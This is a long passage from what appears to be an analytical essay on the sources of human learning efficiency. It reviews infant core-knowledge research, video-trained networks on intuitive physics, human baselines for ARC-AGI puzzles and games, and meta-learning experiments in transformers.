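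So these infants were probably tracking objects, without any idea of "two". This matters for Chollet's list of what people are born with, which includes natural numbers and elementary arithmetic. Spelke (2000) is more cautious. She describes one system for objects and another for approximate quantities, and asks how children build their first concepts of natural numbers from these systems. An adult who counts four shapes in a grid puzzle may well be using a skill she learned in early childhood.

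### Helpers and hinderers

Infant studies usually have small samples, and one famous result has replicated poorly. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants one character helping a climber up a hill and another pushing it down, and reported that the infants preferred to reach for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the study in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

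ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, then ran a replication across many sites. Its report, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, concludes that the preference in the hill scenario is weaker than earlier studies estimated, appears later in development, or doesn't exist. However, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in 2026, found a preference. It used a scene with a ball, where the effect may be larger, and measured looking, which may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach.

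None of this directly concerns the four systems on Chollet's list, since expecting an agent to have a goal is different from approving of it. But it is a reason to trust looking patterns that several laboratories have reproduced more than those based on one small sample.

### Innate or learned

Spelke holds that the core systems work from birth, automatically and without awareness. Some of her best evidence comes from animals, because experimenters can control what an animal has seen. Richard Walk and Eleanor Gibson raised rats in the dark, then placed them on a platform between a shallow step and a deep drop, both covered by clear glass. The rats avoided the deep side on their first exposure to light. Cats raised in the dark wandered onto both sides at first but came to avoid the deep one as their vision improved. The glass made both sides equally safe, so nothing that happened to the cats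 there could have taught them to avoid the drop.

That experiment concerns depth perception, but Spelke places core knowledge somewhere between perception and belief. For core knowledge of objects, she relies on studies of newborn babies and newly hatched chicks. Four-month-olds treat a rod whose middle is hidden behind a block as one connected rod if it moves back and forth, but not if it stays still. Newborns do this too if the motion is rapid and stroboscopic. Spelke takes this as a sign that the superior colliculus, a structure beneath the cortex, is responsible for this ability.

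The newborn results are better evidence of innateness than the drawbridge result, because a five-month-old who is awake ten hours a day has already had about 1,500 hours to watch things go behind other things and come out again. But filling in the middle of a rod is a smaller achievement than expecting a hidden box to stop a screen, so infants could be born with the first ability and learn the second.

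Piaget thought infants built the idea of a permanent object through their own actions, and Cohen and colleagues also describe infants as constructing cognitive abilities step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* discusses several intermediate positions on innateness, including rational constructivism, which holds that infants start with relatively little and revise it by something like statistical inference.

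"Innate" can refer to different things. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) distinguish innate learning machinery from innate content, such as the concept of an object. This distinction is close to Chollet's division between learning strategies and knowledge, and it is no easier to apply. In fetal mice, for example, the retina produces waves of activity that resemble the visual flow an animal sees as it moves. Spelke suggests that these waves may create or sharpen depth perception before the mouse has seen anything. If so, the mouse's brain would be learning from data its own body generated.

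### Networks that learn from video

Researchers can train a neural network without core knowledge, which they can't do with a baby. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. One part of the network turns the video into an internal summary, and another predicts the summary of the missing part rather than its pixels. Its designers did not build in a notion of objects.

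The test copies the infant experiments. The network receives two nearly identical videos, one of which shows something physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a barrier and never comes out. At each step the researchers measure how far the network's prediction was from what came next, and they call this error "surprise". The network passes if the error is larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA picked the impossible video 98% of the time on a test called IntPhys, against about 50% for chance, but only 66% and 62% of the time on two others. Untrained networks stayed near chance.

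A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video still got over 70% right on every property in IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system doesn't need hardwired core knowledge to learn intuitive physics. But the network went through those 128 hours repeatedly, until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, far longer than any infant has lived. The videos were also tutorials that adults had filmed for others to follow. And V-JEPA did no better than untrained networks on solidity, the rule that one object can't pass through another. The drawbridge experiment depends on that rule as much as on the box's continued existence.

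*IntPhys 2* (2025) is a harder test with more complex scenes, and most models score at chance on it. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used it to test whether a network would learn more from a child's own view of the world. They trained V-JEPA on recordings from head cameras worn by three young children and compared it with networks trained in other ways.

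| Learner | Training video | Correct on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's head cameras | 50% |
| VideoMAE, which predicts pixels | The same recordings | 53% |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | Over 1.7 million hours of mixed video | 52% |
| People | None | 96% |

Su and colleagues suspect that visual data alone is not enough, and that children learn partly by matching what they see to how they move. That may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Every network scored at chance, including one trained on thousands of times more data, so the test can't show which training video was better. It is also unclear how a five-month-old would do on these scenes.

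Aw and colleagues had more success with similar recordings. Their network sees one frame of video and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and fills in the rest of the second frame. It has to get the appearance of things from the first frame and their movement from the few visible patches of the second. After training on 868 hours from 34 children, it scored close to 100% on most parts of a test in which a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away objects. A network trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well. V-JEPA 2, trained on the same children's videos, did much worse, so the design of the learner mattered as well as the data.

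The test was fairly lenient. The network was given the hand's final position, and its prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was. The test also left out hidden objects, because remembering them takes more than two frames. Aw and colleagues don't regard their network as a blank slate. They compare its architecture, its learning rule and the fixed procedures that extract answers from it to an innate scaffold, and say the content comes from experience.

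The more familiar video generators still make mistakes that would surprise a baby. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, describe objects that vanish behind a barrier and reappear in impossible places, or pass through solid walls. To correct this, they made 1.5 million five-second animations of objects being hidden, blocked, dropped and struck, about 2,000 hours in total. A model trained on them ranked third of 14 when people compared the models' videos without knowing which model had made each one. Direct teaching can therefore improve how a network handles such events, but no infant gets 2,000 hours of demonstrations designed to teach this one subject. The ranking also doesn't show how often the model was right.

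*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* makes an objection much like the one Bogartz and colleagues made about infants.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) points out that a good score may come from a general sensitivity to how things change over time, without any grasp of physical structure.

Even if a network passed every test, that would show only that these expectations can be learned from video. Infants might still be born with them. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) makes a similar point about networks that develop brain-like specialization, treating them as a source of hypotheses about where the brain's organization comes from. The networks are also trained on head-camera recordings that start at about five or six months of age, or at nine months for the single child. By then, infants have already shown the expectations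 that the networks are supposed to explain.

The networks weaken the argument that infants must be born with this knowledge because ordinary experience is too messy to teach it. That argument now looks poor for simple pushes and supports, but it remains open for hidden objects and solidity.

### Where the efficiency comes from

If infants learn in their first months that objects persist and block one another, part of what looks like efficient learning in an adult is accumulated skill. The adult would have learned these things once, over many hundreds of hours, and reused them in nearly every task since.

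If the expectations are innate, evolution supplied them, and they count as priors. People would then learn quickly partly because they don't start from nothing, which would make them a poor example of what a general learning algorithm can do alone. Innate expectations wouldn't refute Byrnes's version of the compact-capacity view, however, because he claims that the cortex starts from random settings, and the superior colliculus lies outside the cortex.

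The puzzles can't be used to tell these cases apart, because they require only that the solver have the knowledge when it starts. The difference matters more when a developer writes a procedure for finding objects into a small program and reports how little training it needed. If the knowledge is innate in people, the developer has given the program roughly what a baby starts with, but if babies have to learn it, the program has skipped months of learning by looking.

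## Tests of adults: what the human baseline consists of

The ARC Prize Foundation says that people with no special training can solve 100% of its newer tests, because the designers kept tasks after seeing that somebody could solve them. Individual adults the foundation tested solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-2 grids they attempted and finished fewer than half of their plays of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They had also had decades to learn about objects, patterns and games, so even a high score doesn't show how much of their speed came from learning efficiently.

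### Grid puzzles

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Larger samples have done worse. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Most got five random puzzles from either the 400 public training puzzles or the 400 public evaluation puzzles. They had three tries at each puzzle and learned only whether each try was right.

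The average success rate was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles, or 47.8% on the evaluation puzzles counting only first tries. About a quarter of the people given evaluation puzzles left before finishing, so LeGris and colleagues also calculated what the average would be if the dropouts had failed everything they skipped (55.9%) or solved all of it (68.9%). Individuals varied a lot, with a third solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and a sixth solving none.

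These averages partly reflect motivation, since most of the pay didn't depend on correct answers. LeGris and colleagues therefore distinguish performance, how people do under particular conditions, from competence, whether people can solve the puzzles at all. Measured by competence, the result was 98.8%, because 790 of the 800 puzzles were each solved by at least one person.

Five puzzles per person are too few to show much about any individual. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave people up to 75 of the training puzzles in two hours. The average score was 89.5% for 40 people supervised by an experimenter over video, and 80.1% for 220 who worked alone online. Scores in the online group ranged from 13.7% to 100%, even after the researchers excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer.

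The online group started drawing their answers sooner as the session went on, but their accuracy fell slightly. Ahn and colleagues see this as consistent with the puzzles requiring fluid reasoning, which short practice does little to improve. The lack of improvement is weak evidence against the accumulated-skill view, on which some benefit from practice would be natural. However, the researchers had picked puzzles whose rules overlapped as little as possible, and fatigue could have hidden a small gain.

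The data on mistakes are more informative about the expectations people bring to the puzzles. In one puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people drew the right grid on their first try, but more people drew one of three particular wrong grids. People working separately are unlikely to produce identical wrong answers by chance, so they probably shared expectations about what sort of rule to look for. Those expectations would also help them find the right rule quickly in other puzzles.

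Chollet, Knoop and colleagues tested 407 people in person for *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). They made 13,405 attempts at test grids, many from puzzles left out of the final collection, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. Among the puzzles they kept, 66% of attempts succeeded, or 75% when the results were aggregated by puzzle. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle.

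No background factor that participants reported, including occupation and experience with mathematics, programming and puzzles, clearly predicted their performance. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the puzzles measure general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. The finding makes professional training an unlikely explanation for success, but comparing occupations can't reveal the effect of knowledge nearly every adult has, such as how to count or recognise a symmetrical shape.

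### What 100% means

If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 26% chance of solving it, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will. A group can therefore solve nearly every puzzle even if most of its members fail most of them. The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 is exactly 100% because the designers dropped the puzzles that fewer than two people could solve.

The figure shows that the puzzles aren't impossible or hopelessly ambiguous, which matters if machines fail them. But comparing it with a machine's score is misleading, because the machine has to solve every puzzle itself. A model that scored 80% on ARC-AGI-2 would fall well short of the 100% "human" standard, although it would probably beat the average person in the study.

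ARC-AGI-3 used a similar rule for its games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing centre, though the foundation's account of the data it released gives 458 participants. Participants were not told the rules or goals. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and were cut off at 30. Each game was meant to have ten players. It qualified if at least two of them finished every level, and otherwise went back to its developer for changes. With ten players, a game that each has only a 20% chance of finishing would still qualify 62% of the time.

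ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the 25 public games. Together, they show that players finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games are harder, so the typical person probably finishes a smaller share of them.

But people can learn much of a game without finishing it. In the game that only two of 14 people finished, at least ten completed six or more of the nine levels, so they had evidently worked out a good deal about it without being told how it worked.

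| Test | Individual success | Solved by somebody |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 64% within three tries | 98.8%, with no selection |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of attempts at test grids | 100%, after selection |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% of plays finished | 100%, after selection |

### From second-best to median

ARC-AGI-3 scores a machine by comparing its number of moves on each level with a human baseline. At first the baseline was the second-best player's move count. ARC Prize Foundation changed this after noticing that luck could matter too much. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which option was better, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. The baseline is now the upper median, which is the middle player's move count, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even.

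Suppose six of ten people complete a level, in 20, 24, 30, 36, 50 and 90 moves. The old baseline, set by the second-best player, would be 24 moves, and the new one, set by the upper-median player, would be 36. The new baseline is closer to ordinary play, but it still leaves out the four people who never completed the level. If only two or three people complete a level, the two baselines are the same because the second-best player is also the upper-median player. This will tend to happen on the last levels of the hardest games, where the "median" player is someone who got further than most people.

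The foundation says this change, together with a higher cap on the score for each level, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

### Taking away familiar cues

None of these tests varied what people knew beforehand. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, came close by changing a game so that players' existing knowledge was less useful. The player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids an enemy and some spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers told players to finish quickly but didn't explain the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways, usually leaving its underlying structure unchanged, and gave each version to 120 new players.

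| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of an enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised space, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
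| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people did. With all the visual cues masked, players wandered almost at random and took about 11 times as long as in the original. The true slowdown was probably larger, because many people gave up and the time limit was 30 minutes. Some players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

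To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, the researchers trained a learning program with no knowledge of keys or ladders on a smaller version of the game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the places where a player could walk made no significant difference to the program. It took about twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption about visual similarity built into its network. So most of the slowdown in people came from being unable to use what they already knew.

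Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

These experiments are good evidence that human speed at a new game depends heavily on priors, some of which are plainly learned, such as the knowledge that keys open doors. But people still learned far faster than the program when the pictures were masked. On a simple game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while the program needed about 4 million either way. The remaining gap could reflect people's better learning ability, as the compact-capacity view holds, or knowledge that the new pictures didn't remove, such as how arrow keys work, that things fall, and that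 a game has a goal. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they struggled to play the game themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out keys, letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go", so its players lose some of the same help. But it deliberately keeps objects and basic physics as core knowledge. In Dubey and colleagues' game, hiding which things were objects slowed players more than hiding what each object was. First-time players of an ARC-AGI-3 game therefore still have some of the priors that helped most in that experiment.

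### Practice before the test

Children have had less practice than adults, so their results could help show when the ability to solve such puzzles appears. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, made simplified ARC puzzles on three-by-three grids, with one example each. Visitors to an Amsterdam science museum tried them on a tablet. Children aged three to five solved 17.2%, those aged six to eight 49.8%, those aged nine to eleven 73.9%, and everyone older 80.4%. The youngest often copied part of the puzzle.

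Chollet and his colleagues think that children typically have core knowledge before they are four. If so, core knowledge isn't enough to solve even these tiny puzzles. Something else develops over the next several years, which could be either brain maturation or learned strategies. Earlier research cited by Opiełka and colleagues found that training helps children solve visual analogies at a younger age, which suggests that learning is at least part of the explanation. However, the museum was noisy and parents sometimes helped, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

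People tested on an unfamiliar video game have usually played other video games. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which studied people exploring a game with no stated objective, reports that 92% of the children and 79% of the adults analysed had played video games before. Comparing players with non-players would help a little to control for prior experience, but the non-players would still have spent years handling real objects.

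Another approach is to find adults who lack one specific kind of experience. Nam and McClelland (2024), in *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, screened nearly 2,000 people to find 271 who seemed to know nothing about Sudoku. They walked each person through one puzzle that required a particular technique, without stating the general rule, and then gave them 25 practice puzzles with explanations of any errors.

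Only 88 people met the researchers' standard for having learned the technique. Most of them were using it reliably within ten puzzles, and about half within three. They could apply it to different digits with no measurable loss, and to columns instead of rows (or the reverse) after a brief slowdown. Both views are meant to explain this sort of fast, general learning, but two-thirds of the adults didn't show it. Most of those who didn't kept guessing between two likely digits.

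Forty people had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school, and none of them learned the technique to that standard. At the whole group's success rate, about 13 would have. On the accumulated-skill view, school mathematics may have taught the others to keep track of several relations at once and to work out a rule from an example. On the compact-capacity view, people with greater general ability may have been more likely to take those courses. Nam and McClelland suspect that schooling and reasoning ability reinforce each other. Their data can't separate these explanations because they didn't assign participants to algebra courses.

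## Training experiments: networks that learn how to learn

Researchers who train a neural network from scratch, unlike Nam and McClelland, choose everything their learner practises on, so they can change the practice and measure how quickly the network then learns something new. Since 2022, several groups have found that a network trained on a few tasks mostly recalls those tasks, while one trained on enough varied tasks can learn new ones from a few examples. Such a network can end up approximating a very short procedure, though learning to do so takes an enormous amount of practice.

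### Two loops

Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new tasks faster. In the inner loop, the system learns one task from a few examples. In the outer loop, the training procedure measures how well the system learned, adjusts it slightly and moves on to another task. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes knowledge common to all the tasks, which the outer loop supplies, from knowledge specific to one task.

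Designers can write the inner loop by hand. In a method called MAML, the outer loop finds good starting weights, and the inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. (Test-time training also changes a network's weights on the examples of the task at hand.)

Alternatively, the network can develop its own inner loop. The designers put a task's examples into the network's input, have it predict the answer to a new case, and use the error to adjust the weights. After training, the network learns new tasks in context, through changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing an input. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the examples in the input as temporary training data. Most of these experiments use transformers, the type of network behind large language models. When a transformer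 processes an item, it can draw directly on all the earlier ones.

The inner loop may need ten examples, and the outer loop may need millions. Whether such a network is an efficient learner under Chollet's definition therefore depends on whether the outer loop's examples count.

### Predicting the next number

Linear regression is a good test case because mathematicians know the best possible answer. Suppose a hidden rule produces y by multiplying x by 1.9 and adding a little random noise. The network receives two examples, (1, 2.2) and (2, 3.8), and has to predict y when x is 3. Without noise, y would be 5.7.

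Least squares, the standard method, finds the slope with the smallest total squared error. For a line through zero, that slope is the sum of x times y divided by the sum of x squared. Here it is 9.8 / 5 = 1.96, which gives a prediction of 5.88. Ridge regression adds a constant to the denominator, which pulls the estimate towards zero. If slopes come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25, the best constant is 0.25. The slope becomes 9.8 / 5.25 = 1.87 and the prediction 5.60.

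With several inputs per example, the same formula is:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here w is the list of slopes, each row of X holds the inputs of one example, y lists the outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix.

A network could also do well in training without learning anything like this. If every training task had a slope of either 1.5 or −1, the network would only have to work out which of the two applied. The examples above fit 1.5 far better, so it would predict 4.5.

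| Procedure | Slope | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1.90 | 5.70 |
| Least squares | 1.96 | 5.88 |
| Ridge regression | 1.87 | 5.60 |
| Recall of two training slopes | 1.50 | 4.50 |

Many more examples would bring ridge regression very close to 5.7, but the recalling network would stay at 4.5. That network does use the examples, so giving it more improves its predictions on the training tasks. A test on those tasks therefore can't distinguish recall from learning.

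Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on 32 million random rules, each with 20 inputs and no noise, then tested it on new ones. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1. Least squares gets these rules exactly right with 20 or more examples.

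Recall can't explain those results. Even if the network had stored all 32 million rules and could find the closest one every time, its error would have been about 0.2. Another network, trained on only 10,000 rules, did nearly as well as the original, although using the closest of those rules would have given an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues trained other networks on more complicated families of rules. One family was random decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. After 100 examples, the transformer's error was 0.12, while the error of XGBoost, a widely used method for learning trees, was 0.62. But the transformer had practised on exactly this kind of tree, in which only the sign of each input matters. When the researchers gave XGBoost the signs instead of the full numbers, its error fell to 0.31. This closed more than half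 the gap, so priors accounted for much of the transformer's apparent efficiency.

### How many tasks it takes

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task used a rule with eight inputs, and the network received up to 16 noisy examples of it. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the recalling network in the table, doing as well as possible on those tasks but poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

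The researchers found a threshold in the number of training tasks by giving the network more data from the same tasks. The extra data moved the network towards recall when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but towards ridge regression when there were 32,768. With 32,768 tasks, the network performed about as well as ridge regression on tasks it had not been trained on.

It is odd that the network could learn new tasks, because perfect recall of the training tasks would have given the lowest possible training error. The network could learn new tasks only because it did not recall the training tasks perfectly.

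The thresholds were roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for rules with 8, 16 and 32 inputs. The number of tasks needed to cover the whole space of rules grows much faster than that, so the network didn't succeed by practising a close match to every possible rule. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

Later work found similar transitions in other settings. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the threshold remains when the training tasks have more structure, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks the test uses. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used Markov chains, random sequences in which each item depends only on the one before. A network can predict the next item either by identifying which of its training chains produced the sequence or by estimating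 the probabilities from the sequence itself. With enough training chains, the network skipped the memorizing stage.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) gives the best explanation so far of why this happens, at least for regression. Turnbull and Simon studied kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new case with past ones using a fixed measure of similarity, and so can't develop internal representations. As the amount of data grows, these machines learn the average training task, then a simple formula close to ridge regression, and only much later the details that identify individual tasks. They therefore generalize while they still underfit their training tasks, before they memorize them.

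Their account also implies that the threshold depends mainly on how balanced the tasks are. A large random set works mainly because its tasks tend to average to zero and spread evenly in every direction. In one experiment on rules with three inputs, four training tasks chosen to be balanced in this way were enough. The machine generalized almost perfectly and still hadn't begun to memorize after a billion samples. Turnbull and Simon then trained transformers on sets of 256 tasks. Those trained on an ordinary random set eventually memorized it, but those trained on a set adjusted to match a bell curve more closely kept generalizing to the end of training.

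Raventós and colleagues had also considered underfitting. They trained small networks four times longer, found the same threshold, and concluded that underfitting wasn't the whole explanation. Both groups could be right, because their longest runs covered about a billion sequences and memorizing might take far more.

Any linear rule with three inputs is a combination of three suitable others, so four tasks can represent the entire family. Learning from so few tasks is therefore weaker evidence against the accumulated-skill view than it first appears. There is no obvious set of so few tasks that could represent all grid puzzles.

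### Learning from ordinary data

These regression networks trained on a stream of separate tasks. Large language models learn in context even though nobody gives them such a stream in basic pretraining. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) examines which features of ordinary data might be responsible. The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight labelled images and a final one to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels. In the test, two unfamiliar characters had randomly assigned labels, so the network had to use the examples in the sequence.

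In-context learning appeared when the data were bursty, meaning that the character to be labelled had already come up several times in the same sequence. Words are also bursty, since an unusual name may appear ten times in one article and then not for months. In-context learning also required many different characters, and it improved as their number rose from 100 to 1,600. Giving each character several possible labels and using more varied drawings of it helped too. All these changes make memorizing labels less useful or harder.

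Networks that learned better in context usually remembered the fixed labels worse. The two abilities coexisted when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in roughly the proportions of words in natural languages. This makes it plausible that training on ordinary text is a kind of accidental meta-learning, though the experiment used short sequences of images.

Recurrent networks, an older design that passes a running summary from one item to the next, did not learn in context when trained on the same data. Chan and colleagues concluded that both the data and the transformer design mattered. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines show that in-context regression, at least, doesn't require a transformer.

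In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, in-context learning appeared and then faded as training continued. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes this pattern to two strategies that partly compete and partly help each other develop. In its experiments, in-context learning persisted when the examples included the same image the network had to label. So a network's ability to learn can depend on when training stops, as well as on its design and data.

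### From memorizing to general learning

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network could learn to classify kinds of image it had never been trained on. They made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixels of every image in the same random way and shuffled the labels. The mixing destroys the layout of the image, so knowing what a loop or a vertical stroke looks like doesn't help.

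With few training tasks, the network memorized them and gained nothing from the examples in its input. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. It needed at least 8,192 tasks to learn in a general way, improving with each example on new tasks, including ones made from other sets of images. The table shows its accuracy after 99 examples, alongside that of a network trained from scratch on each task by gradient descent. Chance accuracy is about 10%.

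| Images in the test | Meta-trained transformer | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 14.8% |
| Photographed house numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% |

The results on clothing and Japanese characters are good evidence of transfer, because the network had practised only on digits. It scored poorly on photographs, but gradient descent did worse. Ninety-nine scrambled photographs may not be enough to learn much from, so those scores don't show that the transformer's procedure is narrow.

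*Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) argues for a higher standard, under which a system has learned to learn only if it succeeds in completely different domains. Its method relies on large, varied collections of training tasks and can handle tasks with more categories than any it was trained on.

### Combining new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied meta-learning to a long-running argument about language. A child who learns the word "skip" can immediately understand "skip backwards", but the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued that neural networks can't systematically combine known parts in this way.

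The experiment used an invented language whose instructions produce rows of coloured circles. For example, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means repeating the previous word's circle three times, so "dax fep" produces three red circles. Twenty-five adults studied 14 examples and then answered 10 new instructions, getting 80.7% right. A transformer network with 1.4 million weights was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. It got 82.4% right on the same instructions as the adults, whose grammar was not in its training.

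Those two figures are close partly by design, because the researchers mixed human-like mistakes into the network's training answers at about the rate people made them. Their most systematic network got everything right when it gave its single best answer each time. The experiment therefore shows that an ordinary network can acquire this ability through practice, but the resemblance to people is weaker evidence that people acquire it the same way. Lake and Baroni say that no child learns from a procedure like theirs, though children get better at learning words as they grow up.

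On two standard tests of this ability, versions of the network made errors less than 1% of the time when they had to use new words in familiar kinds of sentence. But they failed every time when the answers had to be longer than those in training or the sentences had certain new structures. In the invented language, however, the network got 77.8% of answers right when they were longer than any in the examples, and people got 72.5%. Lake and Baroni suggest that the right practice can encourage this kind of generalization. They conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, but that it won't by itself enable an ordinary network to handle episodes unlike them.

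### Adapting at human speed

In all these experiments, the network is given its examples, whereas a player in an unfamiliar world has to find useful information by acting. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied this kind of learning with an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023).

AdA acts in a simulated 3D world, which it sees in first person. Each task has a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. Such rules may be hidden from AdA. An attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but AdA keeps its memory of earlier attempts at the same task. The outer loop used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn. It rewarded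 AdA on every attempt, so AdA could benefit from exploring in early attempts and using its discoveries in later ones.

The team gave 30 new hand-designed tasks to AdA and to trained human players. Both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA's typical score rose at least as steeply as the human players' did, especially over the first few. On one task, AdA tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then carried out the solution more efficiently on later attempts. The score comparison is rough because the human players reported lag, but AdA clearly learned these tasks within minutes.

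Its preparation took far longer, as AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. Even if each step was a single frame, that is more than a century of continuous play at 30 frames a second. AdA did much worse when it practised on random tasks instead of ones near the limit of its ability. In a separate comparison, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks outperformed agents trained on a pool of 200 million, particularly on the tasks they found hardest.

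AdA also failed at a few tasks that people could solve. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which almost never came up in its training. People have been using one thing to push another since early childhood, so they and AdA came to this task with different priors. Overall, AdA's results show that broad practice can produce human speed at a new task, but they don't show that people get their speed this way.

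### Outside the training range

Garg and colleagues trained a network that closely imitates least squares, but only within a certain range. When they tripled the inputs, the network's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to 0.58. Least squares would still have been exact, because its accuracy doesn't depend on how large the numbers are. Tripling the slopes instead raised the network's error only to 0.028. The network also performed well when all the examples came from one region of the input space and the test case came from another.

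In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a range of linear rules a network must be trained on to handle the rest. They treated each rule as a direction in space and trained networks only on rules within a certain angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the networks did well on new rules only inside the training region. Above it, they did equally well in every direction, including the one opposite the region's centre. Noise raised the threshold to about 135 degrees.

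That is impressive generalization, but the unpractised region was fairly small. A 120-degree cap covers three-quarters of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, the number Goddard and colleagues mostly used. But the threshold stayed at about the same angle in both cases, so the share of rules practised can't be the whole explanation.

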